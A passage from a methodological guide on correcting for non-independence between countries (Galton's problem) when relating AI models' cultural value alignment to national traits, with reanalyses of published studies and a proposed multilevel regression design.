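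A correction can also bias the estimate, for instance when researchers measure the predictor imperfectly. Suppose that wealth raises alignment one for one, that 80% of the true variation in wealth lies between groups of related countries, and that random errors in the national accounts add a tenth as much variation. An ordinary regression would estimate the effect at 0.91 (1/1.1). Comparing countries only within groups would give 0.67 (0.2/0.3), because it discards most of the true variation but none of the errors. The corrected slope would be smaller even though shared history had not biased the original one.

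The psychologist Plamen Akaliyski has used such causal arguments to oppose controlling for non-independence by default. Claessens and colleagues reply that Akaliyski's commentary partly misreads their argument and overstates the concerns. *Non-Independence of Nations* takes a position similar to Akaliyski's and recommends that researchers set out a causal model before choosing any control.

It is good to set out a causal model first, but the uncorrected regression still isn't a neutral starting point. *Parasites and politics* points out that omitting the correction amounts to assuming that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. Few causal models would justify that assumption. An evaluator should therefore report both the corrected and uncorrected estimates, and explain which causes of resemblance the correction is meant to remove. If the estimates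 differ substantially, the evaluator has to choose between them on causal grounds, because the data alone can't show which is right.

The best method also depends on the number of countries and the kind of claim:

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is only about the countries on the list | No correction for dependence | Doesn't support claims about causes or other countries |
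| Dozens of countries, with both neighbours and relatives among them | Distance and language matrices in the same regression | Can still give too many false positives when clustering by distance is strong |
| Fewer than about 20 countries | Effective number of countries, for several assumed strengths of clustering | Only large effects will be significant |
| Clustering is mainly geographic, and a false positive would be costly | Control for the predictor's average within 2,000 km | Misses many moderate effects and does little about shared descent |
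| Another tie, such as a former empire, probably matters | An additional matrix for that tie | The 2023 simulations did not test it |
| Doubt about whether the chosen standard errors are large enough | Placebo predictors with the same clustering | Requires a realistic model of the clustering |
| The proposed cause spread together with language or institutions | Countries that received only part of the package, or experiments with prompts and training text | Few suitable countries, and training experiments are expensive |

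## Checking published links between AI alignment and country traits

Claessens and colleagues could rerun twelve published correlations because they had the data. Readers of an AI value study often have only the correlation and the number of countries. These are enough to estimate roughly the smallest number of independent countries at which the correlation would still be significant.

### The break-even number

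The check runs the p-value calculation in reverse. It sets p at 0.05 and finds the smallest effective number of countries, N, at which t, from the formula given earlier, reaches its critical value. With a correlation of 0.70, nine countries give a t of 2.59, above the required 2.36, while eight give 2.40, just below the required 2.45, so the break-even number is nine. Dividing 4 by r² and rounding up approximates this number to within one country for correlations of 0.3 or more.

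| Correlation | Break-even number | p-value with 12 effective countries | p-value with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.49 | 17 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.52 | 15 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The last two columns show why 6 and 12 are useful benchmarks. In Claessens and colleagues' simulation, 236 nations carried as much information as about six independent ones when 80% of the variation in both variables followed geographic distance. If half of the variation follows distance, scaling that result down with the formula for groups gives about 12 or 13, whether the sample has 49 countries or 125. Shared descent reduces the information less. Even if 80% of the variation follows the language tree, 49 countries carry as much information as about 29 independent ones, and 125 carry as much as about 44.

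These yardsticks are rough, because they come from one simulation and assume a random selection of countries. The check also can't detect outliers or confounding, and it is too lenient if researchers tried many traits and emphasized the strongest correlation. A correlation that fails the check may still be real, but its p-value is not good evidence that it is.

### GPT and distance from the United States

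The best-known correlation of this kind comes from Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*. They asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each. They gave each of 65 nations a similarity score by correlating GPT's average answers on 262 variables with those of the nation's people. Among the 49 nations that also had a score on Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure of cultural distance from the United States, those culturally farther from the United States tended to be less similar to GPT (r = −0.70, or −0.72 using ranks).

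This correlation would lose significance only if the 49 nations counted as fewer than nine independent ones. On the simulation's scale, that would require more than about 60% of the variation in both variables to depend on distance.

Unlike most researchers in this field, Atari and colleagues tried to account for geographic non-independence. They fitted a random-intercept model, which lets each group of countries have a higher or lower baseline. The slope was −0.90 with a standard error of 0.16, which puts it about 5.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 6.7 for the plain correlation. In the simulation with strong dependence by distance, models with continent effects had a false positive rate of 35%, so the true standard error was about 2.1 times the reported one. If Atari and colleagues' groups were continents, the same correction would still leave their slope 2.7 standard errors from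 zero.

A random-intercept model, like the region controls discussed earlier, accounts only for what all countries in a group share, so it misses ties between countries in different groups, such as Britain and Australia or Spain and Mexico. It also assumes that the groups' baselines are unrelated to the predictor, which is doubtful here because cultural distance from the United States varies by region.

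The more serious limitation is that much of the result follows from how the two variables are defined. If GPT gave exactly the average American's answers, its similarity to each nation would be another measure of that nation's closeness to the United States. Both measures would come from the World Values Survey, and they would correlate strongly regardless of how the nations acquired their values.

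This can happen even if GPT's answers are not very American. In a simple example, eleven countries are spaced evenly along a line, with the United States at one end. If a model is two places from the United States, its distances from the eleven countries correlate at 0.93 with the countries' distances from the United States. At three places the correlation is still 0.79, and it reaches zero only when the model is in the middle. The correlation therefore mostly shows where the model lies, and adding more countries along the line would not provide more evidence about that.

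The result is still informative, because GPT could have resembled some other population. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were farthest. These findings describe GPT's distance from particular countries, so they don't require the countries to be independent of one another.

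GPT's similarity to a nation also correlated at 0.85 with the Human Development Index (a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy), at 0.85 with the logarithm of GDP per capita and at 0.69 with internet use. These predictors come from outside the survey, and the first two correlations would be statistically significant with only six independent countries. But they also depend on which answers the model gives. People in richer countries tend to give more secular and individualist answers, so any model that always gives such answers will fit richer countries better, whether or not it learned more about them.

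Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. They used all five parts of WEIRD in one regression to predict the distance between the model and each population. Higher national income was the strongest predictor of a smaller distance (β = −0.47, p = 0.004), and being Western was also significant (β = −0.32, p = 0.047).

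The Western variable accounts for some shared history, but it treats Japan, Nigeria and Iran as equally non-Western. The result for income would lose significance if its true standard error were about 1.5 times the reported one, as in the earlier example of 60 countries in ten groups. The result for being Western would lose significance with almost any correction, so the data don't clearly show that wealth matters more than being Western.

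### One country out of twenty

In Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), dependence between countries is less of a concern than a single outlier. The study asked ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The researchers chose countries with largely separate main languages, so the sample has little duplication by language.

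They scored each country by dividing its distance from the world average by the models' error for that country. A score below 1 means the world average would have been a better guess than the models' answers, and 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1. The United States scored 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13 and Japan at 1.03. Without the United States, the scores have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the United States is more than seven standard deviations above the mean of the other 19 countries. It accounts for 71% of the variance in the scores.

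Sukiennik and colleagues describe the correlations with total GDP and with the amount of web content as "very strong". The GDP correlation is recalculated below from their scores and the World Bank's rounded GDP figures for 2023.

| Countries included | Correlation with total GDP |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.80 |
| Without the United States | 0.33 |
| Without the United States and China | 0.77 |

The result seems safe with all 20 countries, where the break-even number is seven, but not without the United States, where it is about 36, more than the 19 countries left. Still, the United States did not produce the whole pattern. There is a fairly strong relationship among the 18 countries other than the United States and China, but including China hides it because China has an enormous GDP and an average score. Ranking the countries limits the influence of both and gives a correlation of about 0.7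 with or without the United States.

The link with web content is harder to assess. Sukiennik and colleagues estimate each country's share of web content from the share of web pages in its main language, which credits Spain with text from Mexico and Portugal with text from Brazil. They also point out that every other country is far below the United States in both web content and alignment.

The score also depends partly on people rather than models, because its numerator measures how unusual a country's values are. A correlation with GDP could therefore arise partly because countries with large economies have unusual scores on Hofstede's questionnaire. Reporting the models' error separately would be clearer.

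### Climate opinions in 125 countries

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* makes the same kind of claim about beliefs rather than values. People in most countries underestimate how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The study asked four models to predict people's estimates of this share in each of 125 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors tended to be smaller in countries with more internet use (a correlation of −0.49) and higher GDP per capita (−0.52).

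The break-even numbers are 17 and 15. If half the variation in both variables followed distance, the effective number would be about 13, and neither correlation would be significant (p ≈ 0.09 and 0.07). These two correlations are the strongest among the four models. Internet use explained only 8% of the variation in another model's errors, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28 and a break-even number of about 50. Each regression has one predictor and does not correct for region, distance or language.

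Gemini's larger errors in poor countries are also weak evidence that it has less information about them. Its predicted gaps between people's own willingness and what they believed about others' willingness averaged 14 percentage points, compared with a real average of 29, and correlated at only 0.15 with the real gaps across countries. The published averages and intervals imply that its errors correlated at nearly 0.9 with the real gaps. The errors were therefore probably larger in poor countries mainly because people there underestimate each other's willingness more.

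Claude 3.5 Haiku is more informative because its predicted gaps correlated at 0.77 with the real ones. But a reanalysis should test whether its errors cluster among neighbouring countries before treating the 125 countries as independent cases.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, came closest to checking for dependence. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as kissing on a bus or arguing at a party. The human ratings covered 150 combinations of behaviour and situation and came from 25,422 people, mostly students.

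The four models estimated differences between the 90 societies at less than half their real size. This result describes only these models and societies, so Galton's problem does not affect it.

The models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies. Across the 85 societies with a Human Development Index, the correlation between error and the index ranged from −0.52 for GPT-5.4 to −0.77 for Gemini. The break-even numbers are 15 and 7, so dependence between societies is a serious concern for GPT-5.4 but much less of one for Gemini.

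Confounding is a bigger problem. In developed societies, people's ratings differ more from one situation to another, and the models also spread their ratings widely. The models might therefore fit these societies better because of the similar spread, not because they have better information about them. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for the spread of each society's ratings and for how unusual its norms are, the standardized coefficient for development shrank to −0.17 for Gemini (p = 0.004) and −0.14 for GPT-5 (p = 0.03), and was no longer significant for the other two models. Because development and spread correlate at 0.71, the data can't fully separate their effects.

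The results also depend on how accuracy is measured. When Eriksson and colleagues measured how much of each society's difference from the world average a model reproduced, all four models did best in Asia rather than in the West. Even a perfect correction for dependence between countries would therefore not justify a general claim that models represent Western or developed societies better.

In their supplement, they call some confidence intervals "nominal" because the intervals assume independent societies, although shared language, geography and history could make them dependent. They also tested how one society-level trait, the perceived strictness of norms, predicts accuracy, using three different p-values. Gemini's results show how much the method matters:

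| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Societies treated as independent | 0.006 |
| Standard errors clustered by four world regions | 0.003 |
| Strictness shuffled among societies within each region | 0.190 |

The clustered p-value is lower than the uncorrected one, which is a warning sign because clustered standard errors are often much too small with only four clusters. Eriksson and colleagues advise caution for that reason. The shuffling test keeps the differences between regions intact and tests whether the relationship also appears within regions. Its result doesn't rule out a real effect, but it suggests that much of the evidence comes from differences between regions. None of the other three models had a significant relationship by any of the three methods.

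The supplement does not report the same comparison for development, which would be more useful because the claim about development is better known. It does report that models fitted the West and Latin America better than Asia and Africa, with a t-statistic of 9 or more on 88 degrees of freedom. Since this comparison involves only four regions, the t-statistic greatly overstates the evidence that anything about being Western caused the difference.

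One small part of the study avoids the problem by comparing two related societies. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between their answers in English or in Arabic. A correlation across dozens of countries could hide this failure, because a model can score well by reproducing only the differences between Arab and European countries.

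### The price of an hour in 193 countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studied how models treat users from different countries rather than how well they match a survey. Five models acted as a personal assistant that could accept or refuse between $1 and $25 in return for the user waiting an hour. The amount at which a model switched from refusing to accepting was its price for an hour of that user's time.

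The models usually set the highest prices for Europeans and the lowest for Africans. He et al. compared the prices with log GDP per capita in 179 countries and, in a separate regression, with average income in 113.

| Model | Variance explained by GDP | Variance explained by average income |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 29% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 26% |
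| Mistral Large 3 | 9% | 24% |

For GLM and DeepSeek, the correlation with average income is at least 0.9, so it would be statistically significant with only about five independent countries. The correlation between Mistral's prices and GDP is 0.30 and would require 44. But He and colleagues report the variance explained instead of p-values, and they tested every member state of the United Nations. Their figures can describe how the models responded to these prompts even if the countries aren't independent.

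The main uncertainty comes from the prompts. Under one of three wordings, Mistral set a price of $25 for every country, and the figures in the table exclude that wording. GPT-5.4-Mini set nearly the same price everywhere under another wording. For Claude, the share of variance explained by GDP had a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points across the three wordings, which was larger than its average. For questions about a model's general behaviour, the sample is therefore only three wordings, and including 193 countries does not make up for having so few.

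Dependence also matters for whether the models respond to income or to ideas about whole regions. He and colleagues found that, under every wording, GLM and DeepSeek priced the time of people in all eleven South American countries with GDP data below what GDP predicts. If each country were independently as likely to be above its predicted level as below it, all eleven would be below about once in 2,000 tries. The residuals clearly cluster by region, so GDP does not account for everything that neighbouring countries have in common. One possible cause is a regional stereotype, and another is that GDP is a poor guide to wages in South America.

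### Has any AI study modelled descent or distance?

As of December 2026, no published study of AI values appears to have included a language tree or a matrix of geographic distances in its regressions. Several studies use methods that partly address the non-independence of countries, or only seem to.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals people draw from the same stories in different languages. Its regression gives each pair of languages its own intercept, with the aim of "controlling for linguistic proximity". This allows English–French pairs to be more similar than others, but the model includes no information about which languages are related. It also treats the English–French and English–Spanish intercepts as independent, although French and Spanish are closely related.

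*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how models' political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, uses language as its unit of analysis, which is more suitable. Before comparing its results with the World Values Survey, it averages 66 countries' scores by language, weighted by native speakers, so that a dozen Spanish-speaking countries don't count as a dozen cases. But it covers only 16 languages, so a correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant even if the languages are independent.

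Other studies estimate their uncertainty by resampling countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) resamples 40 countries 2,000 times to get intervals for models' average errors on the Inglehart–Welzel map. It draws countries one at a time, which treats Sweden's error as independent of Norway's. If the 40 countries formed eight groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the intervals should be about 1.5 times as wide. Resampling whole groups would be better, although eight is a small number of groups to resample.

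*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) includes country fixed effects, which give each country its own intercept, in regressions on individual people in 64 countries. They prevent national averages from distorting the estimated effects of age or income within countries. The study then averages part of the models' error by country and relates it to development, GDP, internet use and inequality. The fixed effects in the first step don't make the 64 data points in this second step independent, though they can look like a correction for non-independence.

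A language tree may not fit AI models' errors well. When Vicario and colleagues grouped languages by GPT-4o-mini's moral judgments in them, the groups did not clearly match language families. An alignment score also depends on people's answers, which do vary with language. Apparently, nobody has yet estimated the phylogenetic signal in alignment scores.

### Safe, uncertain and untested findings

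A finding in the table below counts as safe if it doesn't rely on countries being independent or would hold even with strong dependence between them. It counts as uncertain if a plausible correction, an outlier or a known confounder could change the conclusion. It counts as untested if nobody has published the analysis that would settle the question.

| Finding | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
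| GPT's answers in 2023 were closer to Americans' than to Ethiopians' | Safe | Compares the model with particular countries |
| Those answers fitted people in richer countries better | Safe as a correlation | Break-even number of 6 |
| Four models understated differences in everyday norms | Safe | Describes the 90 societies studied |
| GLM and DeepSeek put a higher price on time in richer countries | Safe for these prompts | Covers most countries, with a very strong relationship |
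| Wealth matters more than being Western | Uncertain | A modest increase in the standard error would remove the effect of wealth |
| Models represent countries with larger economies better | Uncertain | Depends heavily on how the analysis treats the United States and China |
| Gemini's climate predictions are worse in poorer countries | Uncertain | Break-even number of 15, and errors largely follow the human perception gap |
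| Models know everyday norms better in developed societies | Uncertain | Most of the relationship disappears after adjustment |
| Jian and colleagues' correlations with income, governance and culture | Untested | Rank correlations across 59 countries, with no published correction for descent or distance |
| Greater wealth itself causes a model to represent a country better | Untested | No study separates wealth from language, region and the amount of training text |

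Most of these studies find that models do better in richer countries, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model or questionnaire. Their agreement does little to solve Galton's problem, because the studies cover many of the same countries, including the rich countries of north-western Europe and poorer countries in Africa and South Asia. If an accident of history made the European countries both rich and easy for models to represent, every study would find the same correlation.

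## Building the correction into a new AI value study

Most of these studies average each country's scores and then correlate the averages with a national trait. An evaluator who still has the separate scores for each question, model and prompt wording can instead put them all into one multilevel regression. The regression separates the dependence between countries from the noise in the models' answers, while a simple correlation mixes them together.

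### One regression for all the scores

Let y be the alignment score for country c on question q, from model m, with prompt wording p:

y = α + (β + b_q + b_m) × x_c + u_c + t_l + a_q + a_m + a_p + r_cq + r_cm + r_cp + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The baseline score |
| x_c | The national trait, such as income, with one value per country |
| β | The average effect of the trait, which the study wants to know |
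| b_q, b_m | How much that effect differs for a particular question or model |
| u_c | The part of the country's score that the trait doesn't explain |
| t_l | Anything that shifts the scores of all countries questioned in language l, such as a translation |
| a_q, a_m, a_p | How much a question, model or wording raises or lowers scores everywhere |
| r_cq, r_cm, r_cp | How much a question, model or wording raises or lowers the score of one country |
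| ε | Random variation between repeated samples |

The correction for Galton's problem is in the covariance of the country effects:

Cov(u) = σ_L² L + σ_G² G + σ_I² I

L is the linguistic proximity matrix, and G contains geographic proximities that decline with distance. The matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it gives each country some variation of its own. The regression estimates a variance for each of the three matrices. A standard multilevel model with a random intercept for each country has only the I term, so it still treats Norway and Sweden as unrelated.

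Claessens's tutorial shows how to fit both kinds of country covariance with the R package brms. Large statistical models of this kind don't always converge, and Claessens and colleagues had to approximate the geographic part in some of their reanalyses. A simpler option is to average the scores for each country and regress the averages on x, with the same covariance matrix. If every AI model answers every question for every country, this gives nearly the same result, except that it ignores b_q and b_m.

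Those two terms matter for any claim that goes beyond the questions and models in the study. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared the average answers of real and simulated people in the 27 EU countries and found that the match depended strongly on the model and the question. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short school answers, found that regressions with only random intercepts can lead to overly optimistic conclusions because they treat systematic differences between test items as noise.

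### More samples, the same countries

Suppose a study covers Q questions, M models and P wordings, and draws S samples of each combination. The variance of a country's average score around the value that the trait predicts, leaving aside effects that all countries or all speakers of a language share, is

σ_u² + σ_cq²/Q + σ_cm²/M + σ_cp²/P + σ_ε²/(Q × M × P × S)

More questions, models, wordings or samples shrink only the later terms. The first term, σ_u², describes real differences between countries, which only more countries can average out.

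For example, let σ_u² be 1 and let a single response add noise with a variance of 20.

| Responses per country | Variance from noise | Standard error of β, compared with noise-free scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.73 times as large |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.10 times |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.01 times |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 times |

The first hundred responses are worth collecting. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that the average squared difference between a model's answers and a population's took about 100 samples to stabilize, and that a measure based on the whole distribution of answers took several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. After a few hundred samples, though, the evaluator should spend the money on more countries rather than more samples.

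*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) collected 332,640 responses from ten models, or 30,240 per country, but covered only 11 countries. That many responses is plenty for comparing prompts, which was the study's purpose. But a correlation between alignment and a national trait would have to exceed 0.60 to be significant, even if the 11 countries were independent.

A wording that raises every country's score by the same amount has no effect on β, but one that raises scores only for Arabic-speaking countries can create or hide a correlation with income. An evaluator can measure both kinds of effect by treating the wordings as a sample from all reasonable ones, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes for system prompts and instruction formats in AI evaluation generally.

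### What four languages can show

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used a regression of this family, also called mixed-effects regression. They asked three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying people about various topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the three OpenAI models, then labelled each imagined answer as for or against. The alignment score was the correlation, across topics, between the shares of imagined and real people in favour.

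Their regression predicted this score from a model's benchmark results in the language and its self-consistency, meaning how similar its answers were when they repeated the questions. It included a random intercept for each model, which allowed for some models scoring higher in every language, but no random intercepts for countries.

For the Gemma models, better language skills were associated with better alignment in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative (−0.19, p = 0.004). But each slope is based on only three models. Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 responses for each model and language, which makes the three points more precise but doesn't add more models. Without a term for how well a particular model does in a particular language, repeated runs can enter the regression as extra evidence about the slope.

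Self-consistency was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62. Part of this effect arises because noise in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything else. If noise makes up half of the variance in a model's answers, a true correlation of 0.57 with the population would be measured as 0.40, which is about the highest alignment in the study.

Four languages are enough to show which population a model resembles when prompted in each one. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Portuguese none showed an American bias. Each of these findings is about a single language, so they don't require the languages to be independent.

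Comparing four languages can't show why Portuguese was different. Portuguese has many more speakers than Danish or Dutch, most of them live in a middle-income country, and it is the only one of the four that isn't Germanic. Even with four independent languages, a correlation with any of these traits would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and these four aren't independent because Danish, Dutch and English are closely related.

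### One model answers for every country

An AI study uses the same model to generate answers for every country, whereas an ordinary international survey questions different people in each one. A single quirk of the model can therefore affect the answers for dozens of countries.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, for example, people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied with their lives than average after adjustment for income, health and other personal characteristics. All four models placed these countries near or below average, even though the prompts named the country. The adjusted differences between countries ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 for real people but mostly from −0.5 to +0.5 for the models.

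Errors like these largely follow the similarities between populations. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every population will be wrong in the same direction for similar populations, and the matrices L and G can account for this shared error.

Other shared errors come from language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that the World Values Survey's question about "having casual sex" refers in its Arabic version to sex outside a formal, marital relationship. A model given the English question is therefore answering a different question from the one Egyptians and Jordanians answered. Its scores for all Arabic-speaking countries could then be off in the same direction, however much their people differ. Shared training text, as with Mexico and Peru, can have a similar effect.

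The term t_l accounts for errors in one language's version of the questions, such as mistranslations. L can't fully replace it, because L also links Spanish to Portuguese, whereas a mistranslation affects only one language. L should follow people's first languages, while t_l follows the language of the questions. For example, Nigeria's scores may share an error with Britain's because both countries get the questions in English.

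Testing more models helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among more accurate models and models from the same developer or with the same architecture. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ten models from the United States, Europe and China all gave fairly neutral answers to most questions and progressive ones on issues such as social tolerance. If the errors of ten models had a correlation of 0.6, their average would be only as precise as that of about 1.6 independent models. The regression can't correct for this, because it attributes any error shared by all the models to the country.

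### Spanish as a cause and as a control

The World Values Survey covers 12 Spanish-speaking countries. This simplified causal diagram shows how a shared history could affect their alignment scores:

```
Spanish rule → Spanish language → training text and prompts → alignment score
Spanish rule → institutions and religion → people's values → alignment score
institutions and religion → wealth → people's values
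wealth → training text
```

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether wealth improves alignment. Spanish rule influenced the countries' wealth and language, and language affects the score through the training text. Adjusting for language removes this route from the estimated effect of wealth. The route through institutions and religion remains unless the evaluator measures and adjusts for those too. The evaluator should not adjust for the amount of text each country produces, because wealth could affect alignment partly through it.

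Now suppose the question is whether models fit these countries well because they were trained on a lot of Spanish text, so that language is the cause under study. If the regression gives Spanish its own unrestricted intercept, the 12 countries contribute nothing to the answer, because they all have the same language. With the matrix L, the regression can still compare Spanish with other languages, but it may attribute the effect of the text to shared descent. Either way, the estimate will and should be imprecise, because the 12 countries provide data on only one language.

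The model DeepSeek-R1 fitted the United States, Canada and Chile very well, and it also fitted Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large amount of English and Spanish text explains the fit for the first three countries, but the results for Slovakia and Mongolia show that the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

An experiment can separate language from a country's other traits. Liu and colleagues asked eight models the same questions about each of ten countries, in English and in the local language. The study covered eight local languages, because Argentina, Chile and Uruguay share Spanish. Switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Each country is compared with itself, so wealth and history can't explain the improvement. The number of independent cases is closer to eight than to 240, because the three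 Spanish-speaking countries share their prompts.

Prompting in a country's language may help little once the prompt names the country. Across Liu and colleagues' models, switching to Chinese when the prompt already named China raised the average score from 0.836 to 0.859, but GPT-5's only from 0.895 to 0.898. For Germany, GPT-5 gained almost nothing. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, naming the country helped more than changing the language, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. These experiments test only the language of the prompt. A model may use what it learned from Spanish text even when prompted in English, so training text could have a much larger effect.

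If the prompts don't name the country, as in Vicario and colleagues' study, a model's answers are the same for all 12 Spanish-speaking countries. A correlation between a country's wealth and how closely the model matches it then shows only that richer populations are closer to those answers, not that the model knows more about Chile than about Peru.

### Leaving out a whole region

An evaluator who doesn't trust any language tree can use a check that doesn't need one:

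1. Divide the countries into regions before looking at the scores.
2. Set one region aside, fit the regression to the rest, and predict the scores of the missing countries from their traits.
3. Repeat this for every region.
4. Do the same with single countries instead of regions, and compare the errors.

If the trait explains alignment, a regression fitted without one region should still predict that region's scores. If the predictions work only when the data include neighbouring and related countries, the trait may just indicate which region a country is in.

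Take 12 invented countries in four regions:

| Region | Incomes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |
| D | 8, 9, 10 | 9, 11, 10 |

Income and score have an overall correlation of 0.91 but are unrelated across the nine countries in regions A, B and C. When the evaluator leaves out one country at a time, the root-mean-square error is about 1.1 points both in region D and in the other regions. When the evaluator leaves out whole regions, the error is about 1.0 for A, B and C but 5.1 for D. Without D, the regression line is flat and predicts a score of 5 for all three rich countries, which is no better than guessing the average of the other nine.

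Such a failure shows that the evidence for an income effect comes from a single region, but it doesn't prove that income has no effect. A real effect can also fail the check if it levels off at high incomes, because the regression extrapolates beyond the incomes it was fitted to. The check is fairest when the regions' incomes overlap. Grouping countries by region also misses some ties. For example, leaving out Latin America keeps Spain in the data, so the check is worth repeating with groups of countries that share a language.

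The same check applies to methods presented as improving alignment. The fine-tuning in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), for example, improved predictions of survey answers even for countries outside the training data.

### Problems that the correction doesn't solve

Correcting for the dependence between countries does not ensure that the scores being analysed are meaningful. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

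They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. When the model had to choose on a four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. A regression of the forced choices on national income could have a correct covariance matrix and an accurate standard error, but its result would still depend on the lack of a neutral option.

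Liu and colleagues' results look more stable. When they shuffled the answer options, the countries' new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or more for every model. The two findings are compatible because the prompts in Liu and colleagues' test didn't name a country. Each model gave one set of answers, so the scores differed between countries only because the people in them did. A moderate shift in the model's answers leaves the ranking of countries mostly intact. If the prompts name each country, a change of format could affect countries differently, so the evaluator has to vary the format to check.

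Another problem is that a person's answers to different questions are not independent. For example, someone who wants religion to have a stronger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The usual alignment scores compare answers one question at a time and ignore these links.

A model can match a country's average answers without matching the way its people's answers correlate. Libovický correlated the answers to every pair of 143 questions, first across real respondents and then across repeated runs of a model, and calculated the distance between the two tables of correlations. This distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between the populations of different countries, and about 1.1 to 2.1 between four small open-weight models and people. In one set-up, Mistral's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of another Western country (a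 squared difference of 0.022), but the distance between its correlations and the Americans' was 1.62.

A covariance matrix for countries does not correct for this, because the dependence is between questions. Bundled questions also carry less information, so 40 of them tell us less than 40 independent ones would. The regression above does not account for this dependence, because it treats the r_cq terms for different questions as unrelated.

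### What to report

Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design before running it, as many social scientists do. For a study across countries, the registered plan should include the list of countries, the proximity matrices, the alignment score and the causal diagram. The published results should then include:

- the separate numbers of countries, languages, models, wordings and samples, instead of just the total number of responses
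- the language of every prompt and whether it named the country
- the effect of the national trait with and without the country covariances, with intervals
- the estimated shares of variation that follow language and distance, with intervals
- prediction errors for left-out countries and left-out regions
- results for each wording and answer format, including one with a neutral option
- each country's scores, so that others can try a different matrix

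Ten countries are too few to give usable estimates of the full regression's three variances and its rate of decline with distance. The smallest of Claessens and colleagues' reanalyses had 28 nations. With only ten, the evaluator should instead report the result for several plausible strengths of dependence. For example, a correlation of 0.70 across ten countries has a p-value of 0.02 if the countries are independent, 0.08 if they count as seven independent ones and 0.19 if they count as five.

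A scatter plot labeled with country names is often more informative than any of these p-values, because readers can see whether the trend comes from one bloc. Ten countries are also enough for experiments that compare each country with itself, such as asking about Chile in English and in Spanish, if the significance test counts each language only once.
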